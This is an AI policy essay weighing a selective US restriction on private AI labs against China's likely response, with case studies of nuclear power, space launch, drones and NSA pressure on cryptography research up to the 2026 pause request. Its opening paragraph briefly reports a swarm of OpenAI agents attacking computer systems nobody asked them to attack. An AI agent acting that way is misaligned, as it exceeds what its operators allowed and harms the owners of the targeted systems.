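In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) made the main argument against relying on a gap of this kind, although he wants AI to slow down. He favored slowing because AI had begun to speed up AI research and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed that companies admit permanent outside evaluators, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits, and that democratic governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

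Amodei sees a limit to the second step. If democracies slow down by more than their lead over China, he argues, Chinese projects that have not slowed will pull ahead. In a second essay in November he put that lead at rarely more than six to 12 months, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He therefore wants to widen the lead first. In the September essay he asks Washington to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, protect models against theft and stop unauthorised distillation (The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). Fist, Khan and colleagues likewise recommend extending the American lead to gain time and bargaining power (*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*).

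Amodei's limit is shorter than the slowdown he thinks would be most useful. He writes that an extra "year or two" before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the danger, but a lead of six to 12 months doesn't leave room for that unless China slows down too. The 60-to-90-day waiting period he wants Congress to require would fit much more easily.

Amodei and ChinaTalk differ mainly about whether China would keep its pace. Amodei's limit holds if Chinese developers reach each level of ability when they would have anyway. If they depend on American models as much as ChinaTalk believes, they would reach it later, and the limit could rise towards 13 or 14 months. In the worked example, this would also be the longest that an American restriction could delay the frontier, compared with seven months if the rival keeps its pace. Under a public slowdown, the limit would probably fall in between,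 since American companies would still release models for Chinese labs to copy, only more slowly.

Some Chinese executives think dependence keeps China behind. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, told his staff in July that the company would stop distilling other companies' models, because copying could narrow the gap with the leaders but would rarely let ByteDance overtake them. He acknowledged that ByteDance was falling behind as a result. If a restriction cut off the supply of models to distill, other Chinese labs would have to stop too, which would slow them at first but might make them stronger later.

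How far Chinese developers rely on American models depends partly on whether they can build AI that improves AI. CNAS (2026), an American defence think tank, notes that MiniMax already claims its M2.7 model helped to train itself. Researchers at other Chinese labs think self-improvement may need sophisticated systems that companies relying on distillation will not have built. If they are right, losing access to American models would hurt China most when AI research is speeding up.

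### What a secret programme would leave to copy

Under a selective restriction, the newest American models would be in state laboratories, which publish little and sell nothing. Chinese developers could keep learning from the last commercial models, but these would soon be out of date.

| Channel | Public slowdown | Secret state programme |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation | Continues, from models that improve more slowly | Ends once Chinese models match the last public ones |
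| Published and proven methods | Fewer new ones appear | Almost none appear |
| Shared training material | Suppliers keep selling it abroad | Suppliers of the newest material may have to keep it secret |
| Theft | One way among several | The only way to get the newest models |
| American chips | Depends on export controls | Depends on export controls |

A secret programme would therefore deny China more than an equally severe public slowdown would, and could do so even while American progress continued at nearly its old speed. But the denial would be complete only if the laboratory kept its secrets, and Beijing would have much more reason to steal them. A Chinese company can now get part of what it needs by buying a subscription. If that were impossible, and the models belonged to a foreign army, China's intelligence services would probably make the laboratory one of their main targets.

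A single successful theft could undo much of the denial. Suppose that in the worked example country A advances at 0.7 frontier-months a month and B, without drafting, at 0.8. If B stole A's best model at month 12 and kept advancing at the same speed, the frontier at month 36 would be at 27.6 instead of 25.2. Stolen secrets can also mislead, as the Soviet Union's long pursuit of an abandoned hydrogen bomb design showed, but a finished model is safer to steal than an idea because the thief can test it.

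The Chinese army would also lose from the change. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* finds that researchers with ties to the People's Liberation Army and the defence industry are working on distillation, including ways to avoid detection. Closing American models to the public would deprive these researchers of a source to distil from, while the American military programme would give them a reason to hurry.

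The dependence could also reverse if China took the lead. Most Chinese companies let anyone download their best models, so an American state laboratory could study them for free, but only as long as Beijing allowed the downloads.

### How Chinese officials and experts responded

China's commerce ministry quickly responded to Amodei's September essay, calling it "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). The telecoms commentator Xiang Ligang objected in the *Global Times*, a state newspaper, that Amodei accepted the need to cooperate with China while openly trying to hold it back. Liu Shaoshan, who runs a robotics research programme in Shenzhen, argued that once people describe AI as decisive for national security, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" rather than an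 ordinary company.

Another *Global Times* article, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), quotes experts who see both the call to slow down and the refusal to do so as ways to contain China. One of them, Ma Jihua, predicted that no company would really slow down and said each wanted the others to stop "while they keep running". A selective restriction would seem to prove Ma right, since the United States would openly continue developing military AI.

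Chinese advisers at a forum in Hong Kong in December were milder but still rejected a slowdown. "Development is paramount," said Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, according to the Free Press Journal. He would restrict only systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads a state-linked AI strategy institute, thought the pace of development should depend on evidence and markets, and called for developers to report accidents, as airlines must.

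These statements are better evidence about Amodei's proposal than about a slowdown in general. He had asked Washington to slow American companies and tighten controls on China at the same time, so the ministry may have been responding mainly to the controls. None of the officials had to say what China would do if the United States restricted its own companies and left Chinese chip supplies alone. Kendra Schaefer, who leads technology policy research at the consultancy Trivium, said on the Trivium China Podcast that China takes the risks of AI seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem.

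### Why Beijing regulates AI

China has often restricted its technology companies without following an American example. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) divides China's AI policy since 2017 into four periods. Regulation was light until early 2020, when a crackdown on technology companies began. In late 2022 the government relaxed its rules to help the economy and catch up in AI, and since early 2025 its direction has been less clear. Carnegie's explanation for these changes is that Chinese leaders regulate more when the economy is strong and they feel confident about their technology.

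This pattern suggests that if a selective restriction slowed American companies and China drew closer, Chinese leaders might feel confident enough to control their own companies more tightly. If an American military programme frightened them instead, they would probably relax the rules, as they did when they were trying to catch up. But Carnegie also points out that confidence and economic growth have recently moved in opposite directions, which makes Beijing's next steps harder to predict.

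In May 2026 the Chinese government confirmed that it was speeding up work on a general AI law, which would build on its rules for recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI. According to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*, officials have also been discussing limits on foreign access to the best Chinese models since June, when Washington restricted access to Anthropic's models. Given the timing, Beijing may have been mirroring the American controls, but it could equally have been worried about its own models, since Zhipu's co-founder expected China to match Anthropic's Mythos before the end of the year. Officials had not reached a decision by July.

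Political control gives Beijing another reason to regulate. In September, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on the risks of AI. Sinocism's *Sharp China* describes his main concerns as political security and data leaks. These concerns could lead Beijing to strictly limit what chatbots may say without slowing the training of more capable models.

After President Xi Jinping met President Trump in Washington in September 2026, the two governments announced a dialogue on AI risks, due to begin in November, and a system for notifying each other of AI incidents. By early December the dialogue's status was unclear, and the Free Press Journal reported that the American treasury secretary and the Chinese vice-premier responsible did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November. Gong suggested that the governments start by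 agreeing on what counts as an AI accident. The notification system could warn each side of a dangerous failure, but it would not reveal how fast a secret programme was advancing.

### Chinese military AI

The estimate that China spends more than $1.6 billion a year on military AI relies on contracts from 2020, so it is hard to tell whether an American military programme would push China into a large increase or the increase has already happened. Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese military and security agencies had long tried to use AI for attack and defence, and that the main national AI programmes aim to spread it through manufacturing, health care, education and government.

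Astral Codex Ten describes a strategy that fits this emphasis, in which China accepts weaker models for perhaps ten years while it builds up its own chip industry and tries to put AI into robots, drones and missile targeting faster than the United States does. A country with this strategy might respond to an American military programme with more drones instead of a larger training run, which would raise its military spending on AI but hardly advance the frontier.

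### How large a lead would be enough

Zilan Qian, a researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI, doubts that any measured lead would make American policymakers comfortable with slowing down. Several people in Washington told her that the United States should get further ahead first, but none had a clear answer when she asked how far.

Qian blames what she calls the "but China" bundle, a set of beliefs that make China seem about to win whatever tests of AI models show. One is that China's electricity will decide the race. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two thirds of it, and power is little use to an AI lab without advanced chips. Another is that Chinese researchers are going home, but of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. People also point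 to China's strength in factories, robots and cheap AI products, which are real advantages but do not make its frontier models better.

American companies have encouraged the fear of falling behind China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces their use of it to 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that regulation could leave American firms behind Chinese ones. In *The Race to What?*, Stefan Bauschard (2026) asks how China would react to an overwhelming American lead, a question that supporters of a larger lead seldom answer.

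Qian's argument is about perceptions, and policymakers have some reason for caution, because test results differ by several months and AI that improves itself could quickly change a small lead. But if she is right, export controls and measures against distillation will not by themselves persuade Washington to slow down, because officials will want the next few months of lead as well. If such a government came under public pressure to limit AI companies, it might find a selective restriction attractive as a way to restrain them while still trying to stay ahead.

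## Nuclear power, space launch and drones: three restricted industries

The United States has previously restricted private companies while funding state or military work in nuclear power, space launch and drones. Foreign competitors gained ground in all three industries, but the American restrictions contributed much more to those gains in some industries than in others.

### Nuclear energy

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* gave the government control of almost all nuclear technology. The new Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a civilian agency, owned all fissile material, the plutonium and enriched uranium that can sustain a chain reaction, and nearly every plant that made it. Companies could run those plants under contract but not own them. Congress abolished patents on inventions useful only for weapons or for making fissile material, compensated the holders, and required inventors to report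 new inventions of this kind to the AEC. Information about weapons, fissile material and nuclear power was secret from the start unless the AEC decided that publishing it would do no harm. Anyone who passed it on to injure the United States could be executed.

The Act provided for commercial licences, but it barred the AEC from licensing equipment that produced fissile material as a by-product. An ordinary uranium reactor makes plutonium as it runs, so the licences were nearly useless for power stations. Scientists needed no licence for research, however, and Congress told the AEC to fund private research and distribute small amounts of material. *Nuclear Power*, a Michigan Law Review article, describes the production and use of fissile material under the Act as a government monopoly.

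The US government put most of its effort into weapons, followed by submarine reactors and then electricity. The American stockpile grew from about ten bombs in 1946 to about 300 in 1950 and more than 1,000 in 1953.

| Year | Weapons and submarines | Electricity |
|---|---|---|
| 1949 | First Soviet atomic bomb | |
| 1951 | | An American experimental reactor lights four bulbs |
| 1952 | First British atomic bomb; first American hydrogen device | |
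| 1954 | The US Navy launches *Nautilus*, the first nuclear submarine | Obninsk, Soviet Union, 5 megawatts |
| 1956 | | Calder Hall, Britain, about 50 megawatts from its first reactor |
| 1957 | | Shippingport, United States, 60 megawatts |

The Soviet power station started three and a half years before the American one, and the British station more than a year before. The Act was probably not the main reason the American station came later. From 1951 the AEC let groups of American manufacturers and electricity companies study its reactors, and they concluded that a plant would pay only if the government also bought its plutonium. Coal was cheap, so few companies would have built a nuclear power station then even if the law had allowed it. Foreign companies did not take the place of American ones, because state bodies built both Obninsk and Calder Hall, and Calder Hall mainly produced plutonium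 for British bombs.

The Soviet programme was well under way before the Act. Stalin had made the bomb the highest priority a year earlier, and the first Soviet reactor started up in December 1946, before the AEC took over the American plants. Obninsk grew out of that weapons work, and the Soviet government ordered it in about 1950.

The Act had a clearer effect on Britain, an ally that had merged its own bomb project into the Manhattan Project. It barred the AEC from sharing even industrial information with other countries until Congress was satisfied with international safeguards. In January 1947 British ministers secretly decided to build a bomb. They also wanted one for prestige, so they might have gone ahead anyway, but without American help they had to develop their own reactors, including those at Calder Hall. A government that closes its laboratories to everyone may therefore push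 friendly countries, as well as hostile ones, into building their own.

Congress relaxed the monopoly in 1954. *Atomic Energy Acts*, an encyclopedia entry, attributes the change partly to the Soviet thermonuclear test of August 1953, which made extreme secrecy look pointless and allies more valuable, and partly to Republicans who had always favoured private ownership. Companies could own reactors under licence, but the government owned the fuel until 1964.

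American industry then caught up quickly, with help from the military programme. Shippingport's reactor came from a design for an aircraft carrier, and its builder, Westinghouse, had also built the reactor for *Nautilus*. Westinghouse and General Electric went on to sell water-cooled reactors around the world, while Britain exported only two of its own type, to Italy and Japan. Years of military funding had paid for a design that no electricity company would have financed. The state therefore sped up nuclear power, but restricting companies contributed little because there was hardly any private industry to restrict.

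### Space launch

In the 1970s, a company that wanted to put a satellite in orbit had to go through NASA, the civilian space agency, which bought a rocket from one of a few American manufacturers, according to the FAA's *Origins of the Commercial Space Industry*. These manufacturers already had working rockets when President Nixon approved the space shuttle in 1972. He directed that the shuttle replace all but one of these single-use rockets (Smith, 2005, *Space Launch Vehicles*). The government stopped paying for production of the older rockets in 1983.

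The Reagan administration encouraged private space launches from 1982, and in 1984 Congress created a licensing system for them. But companies stayed away because they didn't think they could compete with the Shuttle's subsidised prices. A government can therefore restrict an industry without meaning to, by selling a competing product below cost.

The Air Force did not want to depend on the Shuttle alone, so in 1984 it won approval for its own large backup rocket, later called Titan IV. Meanwhile, the production lines for the smaller Delta and Atlas rockets were closing.

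On 28 January 1986 the shuttle Challenger exploded, killing its crew of seven. A Titan rocket exploded in April, and a Delta failed in May, which also grounded the similar Atlas. *Setting Space Transportation Policy for the 1990s* (Congressional Budget Office, 1986) estimated that new rockets would take two to three years to build, leaving the United States with virtually no launch capacity until 1989. *Shaping the U.S. Space Launch Market* (O'Connor and Curlee, 2025) counts fewer than ten American launches a year for the two years after the Challenger accident, about half the earlier rate.

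The armed forces suffered too, because they had designed many satellites to fit the Shuttle and could not move them to other rockets. In response, Congress raised the military's order for Titan IV rockets from 10 to 23 in 1986 and approved a new medium-sized rocket. President Reagan also took most commercial satellites off the Shuttle, and in August 1989 a private American company finally put one into orbit under the new licensing system.

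### How Ariane won the market

Clapp (1994), in *The US Commercial Space Launch Program and the Department of Defense Dilemma*, calculates that the United States launched every commercial satellite from 1965 to 1981. The European rocket Ariane later took the lead. Of the 74 commercial satellites launched from 1988 to 1992, Ariane carried 64.9 per cent and American rockets 25.7 per cent.

Ariane's rise began well before the accident. European governments approved it in 1973, partly because the United States had agreed to launch a Franco-German communications satellite, Symphonie, only if its owners did not use it commercially. That restriction helped create Ariane, and the Shuttle policy later left it with fewer rivals. Ariane first flew in December 1979. It was due to launch nine of the 21 communications satellites planned for 1985, and the Shuttle the other 12, according to the Christian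 Science Monitor's *Cloudy future overshadows shuttle success*, from August of that year. By 1985 Arianespace, which sells Ariane launches, had 41 on order, nearly half for customers outside Europe, according to Garcia's 1994 law article, *Heaven or Hell*.

So Ariane already had about 43 per cent of the market while the Shuttle was still flying. At most, the accident and the lack of private American rockets account for the rise from there to 65 per cent. Even that comparison is rough, because one figure comes from a single year's plans and the other from five years of launches. Ariane also could not exploit the accident immediately, because one of its own rockets failed in May 1986 and it did not fly again until September 1987. Its launch site in French Guiana could handle only about 11 launches a year.

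Ariane also had advantages that did not depend on American policy. Its makers designed it for communications satellites and offered 16 versions, some of which could carry two satellites at once. Launching from near the equator saved about 15 per cent in energy. European governments subsidised it, and Garcia thinks they gave it more support than the American government gave its own launch companies. The evidence on price is mixed. NASA cites consultants who in 1982 put a Shuttle launch at $17.5 million and an Ariane launch at $31 million, but Garcia describes the Shuttle as more expensive. The Shuttle was fully booked through 1985, so customers who needed to launch sooner had reason to choose Ariane even if it was more expensive.

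Clapp's cost figures suggest that military priorities continued to hurt American launch companies after the restriction had ended. With a full load, American rockets cost up to a quarter less per pound than Ariane. However, their makers had designed them for military satellites, and commercial ones fitted badly. They flew less than 80 per cent full on average, compared with more than 90 per cent for Ariane, so they cost over $17,500 a pound, compared with Ariane's $12,200 to $15,600. The government also converted one of the launch pads for the commercial Titan 3 to military use. The only other suitable pad was then out of action for two years, and customers went elsewhere.

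Ariane took this market without better technology. Clapp rates its engines as less efficient than any of the American ones. Customers wanted reliable launches at a good price, which didn't require the most advanced rocket.

The state programme did not advance the frontier for long, either. The Shuttle was the most capable launcher of its time, but NASA spent $1.2 billion on the X-33, a prototype for a reusable successor, and cancelled it in 2001. The next big advance came from SpaceX, a private company that NASA supported with contracts to supply the space station. In December 2015, SpaceX landed the booster of an orbital rocket for the first time. By its own figures, quoted in Advanced Television's *SpaceX winning launch race*, it won 45 per cent of the available launch contracts in 2017 and Arianespace won 40 per cent. The United States had lost the launch market in less than a decade and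 took about three decades to win it back.

### Drones

American drone rules restricted flying but left companies free to design and build drones. Until a general rule took effect in August 2016, hobbyists could fly small drones without special permission, but businesses needed an exemption from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), according to the law firm Winston & Strawn. The FAA had been working on the rule since 2008, according to AIN's *The Story Behind Part 107, the Small UAS Rule* (2016). It granted the first exemptions in September 2014 and had approved more than 5,500 by the time the rule took effect, mostly for aerial photography (General Aviation News, 2016). Pilots needed a licence, and many businesses flew illegally, according to *New FAA Rules Make Commercial Drone Flights Legal, Practical* (Rash, 2016).

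Government agencies could fly drones more easily, because the FAA could authorise their flights case by case. Meanwhile, the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan increased demand for military drones. The American armed forces had about 170 in 2002 and about 7,500 in 2010. The best known were the Predator and the Reaper, which could carry missiles, but most were Ravens, which weigh about two kilograms and can be launched by hand. The combination of FAA rules and military demand looked much like a selective restriction, although the FAA wanted to prevent collisions and had no plan to favour the military.

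The Chinese company DJI, founded in 2006, came to dominate the civilian market in the same years. In 2013 it began selling the Phantom, a small drone that worked out of the box. Its strongest American competitor, 3D Robotics, stopped making drones in 2016.

No single series follows DJI's market share from year to year, and the estimates in the table measure different things. *DJI controlling the drone industry in China* (2018) gives a research firm's estimate of sales in one price range. *Key Insights* and *Understanding Key Segments* both come from DroneAnalyst's annual report on the industry. Drone Industry Insights counted entries in an American drone database. ABI Research estimated the commercial market, and Drone Industry Review (2025) summarised several studies.

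| Year | What the estimate covers | DJI's share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Drones costing $500 to $1,000, North America | 36% | *DJI controlling the drone industry in China* |
| 2019 | Commercial drones | about 74% | *Key Insights* |
| 2020 | Commercial drones | 69% | *Key Insights* |
| 2020 | All drones in an American database | 76.1% | Drone Industry Insights |
| 2021 | Commercial drones | 54% | *Key Insights* |
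| 2021 | Small commercial drones | 66.6% | ABI Research |
| 2021 | Consumer drones | over 94% | *Understanding Key Segments* |
| 2024 | Civilian drones worldwide | 60–75% | Drone Industry Review |

These figures give little support to the idea that FAA rules caused DJI's success. DJI had a large share several years after the FAA lifted the main restriction. When its commercial share fell in 2021, Autel, which is also Chinese, gained more than any other competitor. DroneAnalyst attributes the fall to more competition, attention from regulators and DJI's reluctance to make anything except four-rotor drones.

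DJI also first grew by selling to hobbyists, whom the rules hardly affected. Its factories were in Shenzhen, close to suppliers that already made cameras, batteries and motion sensors for smartphones. It designed most of the important parts itself and cut prices faster than 3D Robotics could.

France introduced rules for commercial drones in 2012, four years before the United States, and had a strong manufacturer in Parrot. Parrot still lost to DJI. It cut about a third of its drone staff in 2017 and gave up toy drones in 2019. This suggests that early permission is not enough to protect a domestic industry.

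In April 2015 the consultancy Oliver Wyman argued that the FAA's delay was driving the industry abroad, and noted that Google was moving much of its drone research overseas. DJI also told the US Senate that inflexible rules make innovators leave (DJI's *Prepared Statement*), but it sold drones in the US and was asking for looser rules. The rules probably did slow services that needed long flights or special aircraft, such as delivery. This was a loss of private work, but little of it went to DJI.

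Military funding did little to help American civilian drone manufacturers. DroneDJ (2020) put American companies ahead in drones for both military and civilian use, led by AeroVironment, the maker of the Raven, while DJI dominated the commercial market. A company that sold expensive, rugged aircraft to the army had little reason to build a $1,000 camera drone.

That later became a military problem. Both sides in the war in Ukraine have used DJI drones to find targets and drop grenades, and the Pentagon now wants large numbers of cheap drones that American industry struggles to supply. In December 2025 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) barred new foreign-made models from the American market unless the defence or homeland security department cleared them (Thubron, *The FCC just banned foreign-made drones from entering the US*). In April 2026 the Pentagon urged the FCC to reject DJI's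 appeal, and the FCC's chairman called a domestic supply chain a priority (Broadband Breakfast, *Defense Department Urges FCC to Oppose DJI Petition Over Security Risks*, 2026).

In August the FCC proposed extending the ban to some models already on sale, including any with heat cameras or crop sprayers (PetaPixel, *The FCC Is Weighing a Retroactive Ban on DJI Drones*, 2026). Farmers and rescue teams rely on such drones. *Is the US banning drones from China* (Razdan, 2026) mentions public comments supporting the Chinese devices. Ten years after the FAA relaxed its rules, the government was trying to use an import ban to create the industry that had not grown on its own.

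### When rivals filled the gap

| | Nuclear energy | Space launch | Drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the United States held back | Private ownership of reactors and fissile material | Private rockets, mainly through subsidised competition | Commercial flights |
| What the state paid for | Bombs and submarine reactors | The Shuttle, then Titan IV | Surveillance and strike drones |
| The military frontier | Advanced quickly | Stalled for about three years after 1986 | Advanced quickly, but not in cheap small drones |
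| The civilian frontier | First American power station one to three years behind | Few big advances until SpaceX | Moved to China |
| What rivals did | Continued their own state programmes | Europe took most of the market | DJI took most of the market |
| How much of the rivals' gain the restriction explains | Little | A moderate part | Little |

Space launch is the clearest case of foreign suppliers filling the gap left by a restriction. Europe already had a working rocket, and satellite owners could not wait and were free to buy abroad. In nuclear energy, there was little market for foreign suppliers to take. In drones, the restriction covered commercial use, while DJI built its lead by selling to hobbyists.

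The cases also come from a biased sample, because people remember the industries in which a foreign competitor won. In 1973 the United States banned civilian supersonic flights over land, while its armed forces continued to fly supersonic aircraft. No foreign industry grew up to supply civilian supersonic flights. Airlines flew only 14 of the British and French Concordes and retired the last in 2003, because the aircraft burned too much fuel and the ban also applied to foreign airlines. Restricting an industry at home helps foreign rivals only if the restricted work can be profitable.

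A country can also win a market without advancing the frontier. Ariane outsold American rockets for years with less efficient engines. Europe, which is country B in the worked example, took the customers but never moved faster than the old frontier, so the most advanced launchers probably arrived later than they would have without the Shuttle policy. DJI did advance the frontier in small drones, but it would probably have done so whatever the FAA allowed.

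### Which case AI resembles

As a technology, AI is most like drones, because companies developed it for ordinary customers before the armed forces adopted it. The nuclear comparison is poor because the American state invented the bomb and owned the whole industry before Congress restricted it. An AI law modelled on the 1946 Act would have to take existing businesses away from their owners. Two specialists cited by Gibbons add that nuclear weapons offer no parallel to releasing a general-purpose model that anyone can use and improve.

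The nuclear comparison works for hardware. The Atomic Energy Commission controlled nuclear technology by owning a scarce material, and a government could try to control AI through advanced chips, which few factories can make. But unlike plutonium, a trained model is a file that a thief or a customer can copy.

A selective restriction on AI would be most like the Shuttle decision. The government would stop companies that already had a working product and a foreign competitor close behind, and replace them with a state programme. However, four differences would change the result.

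First, AI customers can switch suppliers much faster than satellite owners could. In 1986, a satellite owner had to wait for a place on another rocket and perhaps redesign the satellite. A software company can often replace an American model with a Chinese one in days, so a Chinese developer could win customers much sooner than Arianespace did.

Supply would still limit the gain. Chinese developers can serve only as many customers as their chips allow, just as Arianespace could launch only as many rockets as its site could handle. Free models that customers run on their own machines would ease this limit but bring in little money.

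Third, revenue probably does more to advance the frontier in AI than it did in space launch. Arianespace could satisfy its customers by using its earnings to build more rockets of the same kind. An AI developer that did not spend its earnings on better models would soon lose its users, so a Chinese company with American customers and enough chips would be more likely than Arianespace was to advance the frontier.

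Finally, the same AI model can serve soldiers and civilians with only modest changes, which was not true of a Reaper or a satellite launcher built for the Air Force. A military laboratory could in principle replace much of the lost civilian work at once by releasing its models to companies, but it would have to give up secrecy. Under the 1946 Act, American companies got no benefit from military reactors until the government agreed to share them.

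The Shuttle also suggests a risk for the armed forces. The Air Force rightly kept a backup rocket because it distrusted a single system. A defence ministry that relied on a single state AI laboratory would have no backup, and private companies might take years to recover if it turned to them again. American reactor makers recovered within about a decade of 1954 because military work had kept their engineers working on similar machines. American launch companies took about three decades, and American makers of small civilian drones have still not caught up with DJI.

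## Cryptography: the NSA and private research from the 1970s to 2026

Cryptography, the mathematics of making and breaking codes, is the closest precedent for restricting AI selectively. The NSA has researched it in secret for decades and has repeatedly tried to limit what universities and companies do in the same field. In 2026 it tried to do the same with AI companies.

### Two discoveries of public-key cryptography

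Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages had to agree on a secret key first. Public-key cryptography removed that step by giving each person two keys, a public one that anyone can use to encrypt a message and a private one that decrypts it. Mathematicians at GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, were the first to discover the technique. James Ellis showed in 1970 that it was possible in principle, and in 1973 Clifford Cocks, a new recruit, worked out a practical method. Holden's *Quantum cryptography is unbreakable. So is human ingenuity* reports that the British government classified the work and made no use of it, and that the idea of electronic commerce apparently never occurred to GCHQ.

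The Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026) credits Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman with introducing public-key cryptography, which they published in 1976. A year later Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT introduced RSA, the first practical version available to the public, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It*. RSA was essentially Cocks's method, so GCHQ's secret lead had lasted about four years. GCHQ did not reveal the method until 1997. By then online shops and banks depended on public-key cryptography, and they had it only because academics had repeated GCHQ's work.

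### Pressure on open research

The NSA feared that open research would teach foreign governments to make codes it could not read and to break American ones. In July 1977 one of its employees, Joseph Meyer, warned the engineering society IEEE that papers at a coming conference might violate the law on weapons exports. The agency denied having sent him, and a Senate committee later accepted its denial. The conference went ahead, but on the advice of Stanford's lawyers, Hellman presented his students' work himself, because the university could defend a professor more easily than a student. MIT held back copies of the RSA paper for a few months while its lawyers considered the risk.

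In 1978 the US patent office issued secrecy orders on two inventions at the NSA's request. One was a cipher device by George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin. The other was a cheap voice scrambler by Carl Nicolai, an inventor in Seattle, and three partners. The inventors went to the press. The government lifted Davida's order within about two months and Nicolai's after about six.

The NSA also tried to influence research through funding. In 1980 the National Science Foundation told Adleman that it would not fund part of his work because the NSA wanted to fund it instead. Adleman objected that the agency might then control what he published. In 1981 a committee of academics and NSA officials agreed on a compromise under which researchers could send the agency their papers before publication and refuse any changes it requested. Davida, who sat on the committee, dissented. Open research kept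 growing under this arrangement.

The agency had much more success with IBM. In 1974 the company was designing the cipher that became the American government's standard, and its researchers found a general technique for attacking ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis. The NSA already knew the technique and asked IBM to keep quiet. IBM did, and the technique stayed secret until Shamir and another Israeli academic, Eli Biham, published it in 1990. For 16 years, designers elsewhere did not know to protect their ciphers against it. In 1987 the Japanese telephone company NTT published a cipher that proved badly vulnerable.

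The NSA could delay a discovery for many years when a single company had it and was willing to cooperate, but for a few months at most when academics wanted to publish it.

### Export controls and the Clipper chip

In the early 1990s American law classed strong encryption software as a munition. From 1992 companies could fairly easily export programs with keys of up to 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so the 128-bit version of Netscape's web browser for Americans had about 3 × 10²⁶ times as many possible keys as the export version. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, used spare computers to read a message encrypted by the export version in eight days.

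The government also tried to supply encryption itself. In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls with a secret cipher designed at the NSA. Two government agencies would each hold part of every chip's key, so that police with a warrant could listen in. Clipper was voluntary, but officials hoped to make it the standard by buying thousands of phones. They persuaded AT&T to put it in a phone that the company had planned to sell with another cipher. The chip worked, but few private customers wanted it because they did not trust it. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Labs, found a flaw in the arrangement for holding keys, and by 1996 the government had given up on Clipper.

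Foreign developers meanwhile sold what American companies could not export. Researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries in 1999, an increase of 149 in 18 months, and judged them about as good on average as American ones. Tatu Ylönen in Finland wrote SSH, which became the usual way to log in to distant computers. Eric Young and Tim Hudson in Australia wrote the software that grew into OpenSSL, which much of the web later used. The count did not measure market share, however, and American companies still dominated browsers and operating systems. When Washington lifted most of the controls in January 2000, they could offer full-strength versions abroad.

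The controls therefore held back strong encryption in exported American software for most of a decade, but they barely slowed cryptographic research. American researchers could still publish, and foreign researchers were by then among the leaders in the field. In 2000 the US government chose a cipher by two Belgians as its new encryption standard after an open competition. In 2015, after the export policy had ended, researchers found that many websites still accepted the weak export versions, which left the sites' users open to attack.

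The NSA also lost some of the trust it would need to ask for restraint. Documents Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed that the agency had pushed a flawed random number generator into a standard from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST withdrew its recommendation of the generator in 2014. Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make the generator the default in one of its products (recounted in Freedom Bunker's *It's About Keeping It From You*, 2026). RSA denied ever trying to weaken its products. In The Intercept's *A Redaction Re-Visited* (2016), Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, said he had heard that foreign buyers had grown wary of American encryption products.

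### The request to pause in 2026

In the 1990s the NSA mainly worried about the spread of codes it could not read, and it tried to stop them from spreading. By 2026 its main worry was that AI companies were finding weaknesses in codes that everyone used, including the American government.

In July these companies still published such findings freely. On 28 July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described a serious weakness in HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital documents. HAWK was meant to withstand quantum computers, which could in theory break RSA. Its team withdrew it from NIST's selection process the next day, according to ITWeb's *The lock that will always be broken*. Publication had exposed the weakness before HAWK came into wide use. Willison (2026) quotes Green's view that there could hardly have been a better time for AI to become good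 at this kind of work, because the internet was already replacing its old public-key methods.

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), published by the news site Axios on 6 December, reported that the companies and the Trump administration had begun private talks that summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests models, that they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics relevant to breaking encryption. They had not broken it, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration then asked them to pause this work.

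The public learned of it within about ten days. thezvi, in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, dates several of the events below.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 25 November | The computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes that the labs are almost certainly sitting on major cryptographic discoveries |
| 30 November | Anthropic publishes four theoretical papers; a group of outside cryptographers finds no threat to current standards |
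| 2 December | The NSA tells operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which should resist quantum computers |
| 3 December | *The New York Times* reports that the NSA asked Anthropic and OpenAI to pause their cryptography research |
| 5 December | OpenAI and Anthropic issue a joint statement |
| 6 December | Axios reports that the administration has also held back unreleased models |

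The *Financial Times*, cited in HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*, traced the request to an unpublished discovery, not to the papers of 30 November. Ollie Whitehouse, technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed that this discovery was new and valid but saw no immediate danger. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reported that the NSA and two other American agencies had also said on 2 December that recent advances in AI posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to encryption.

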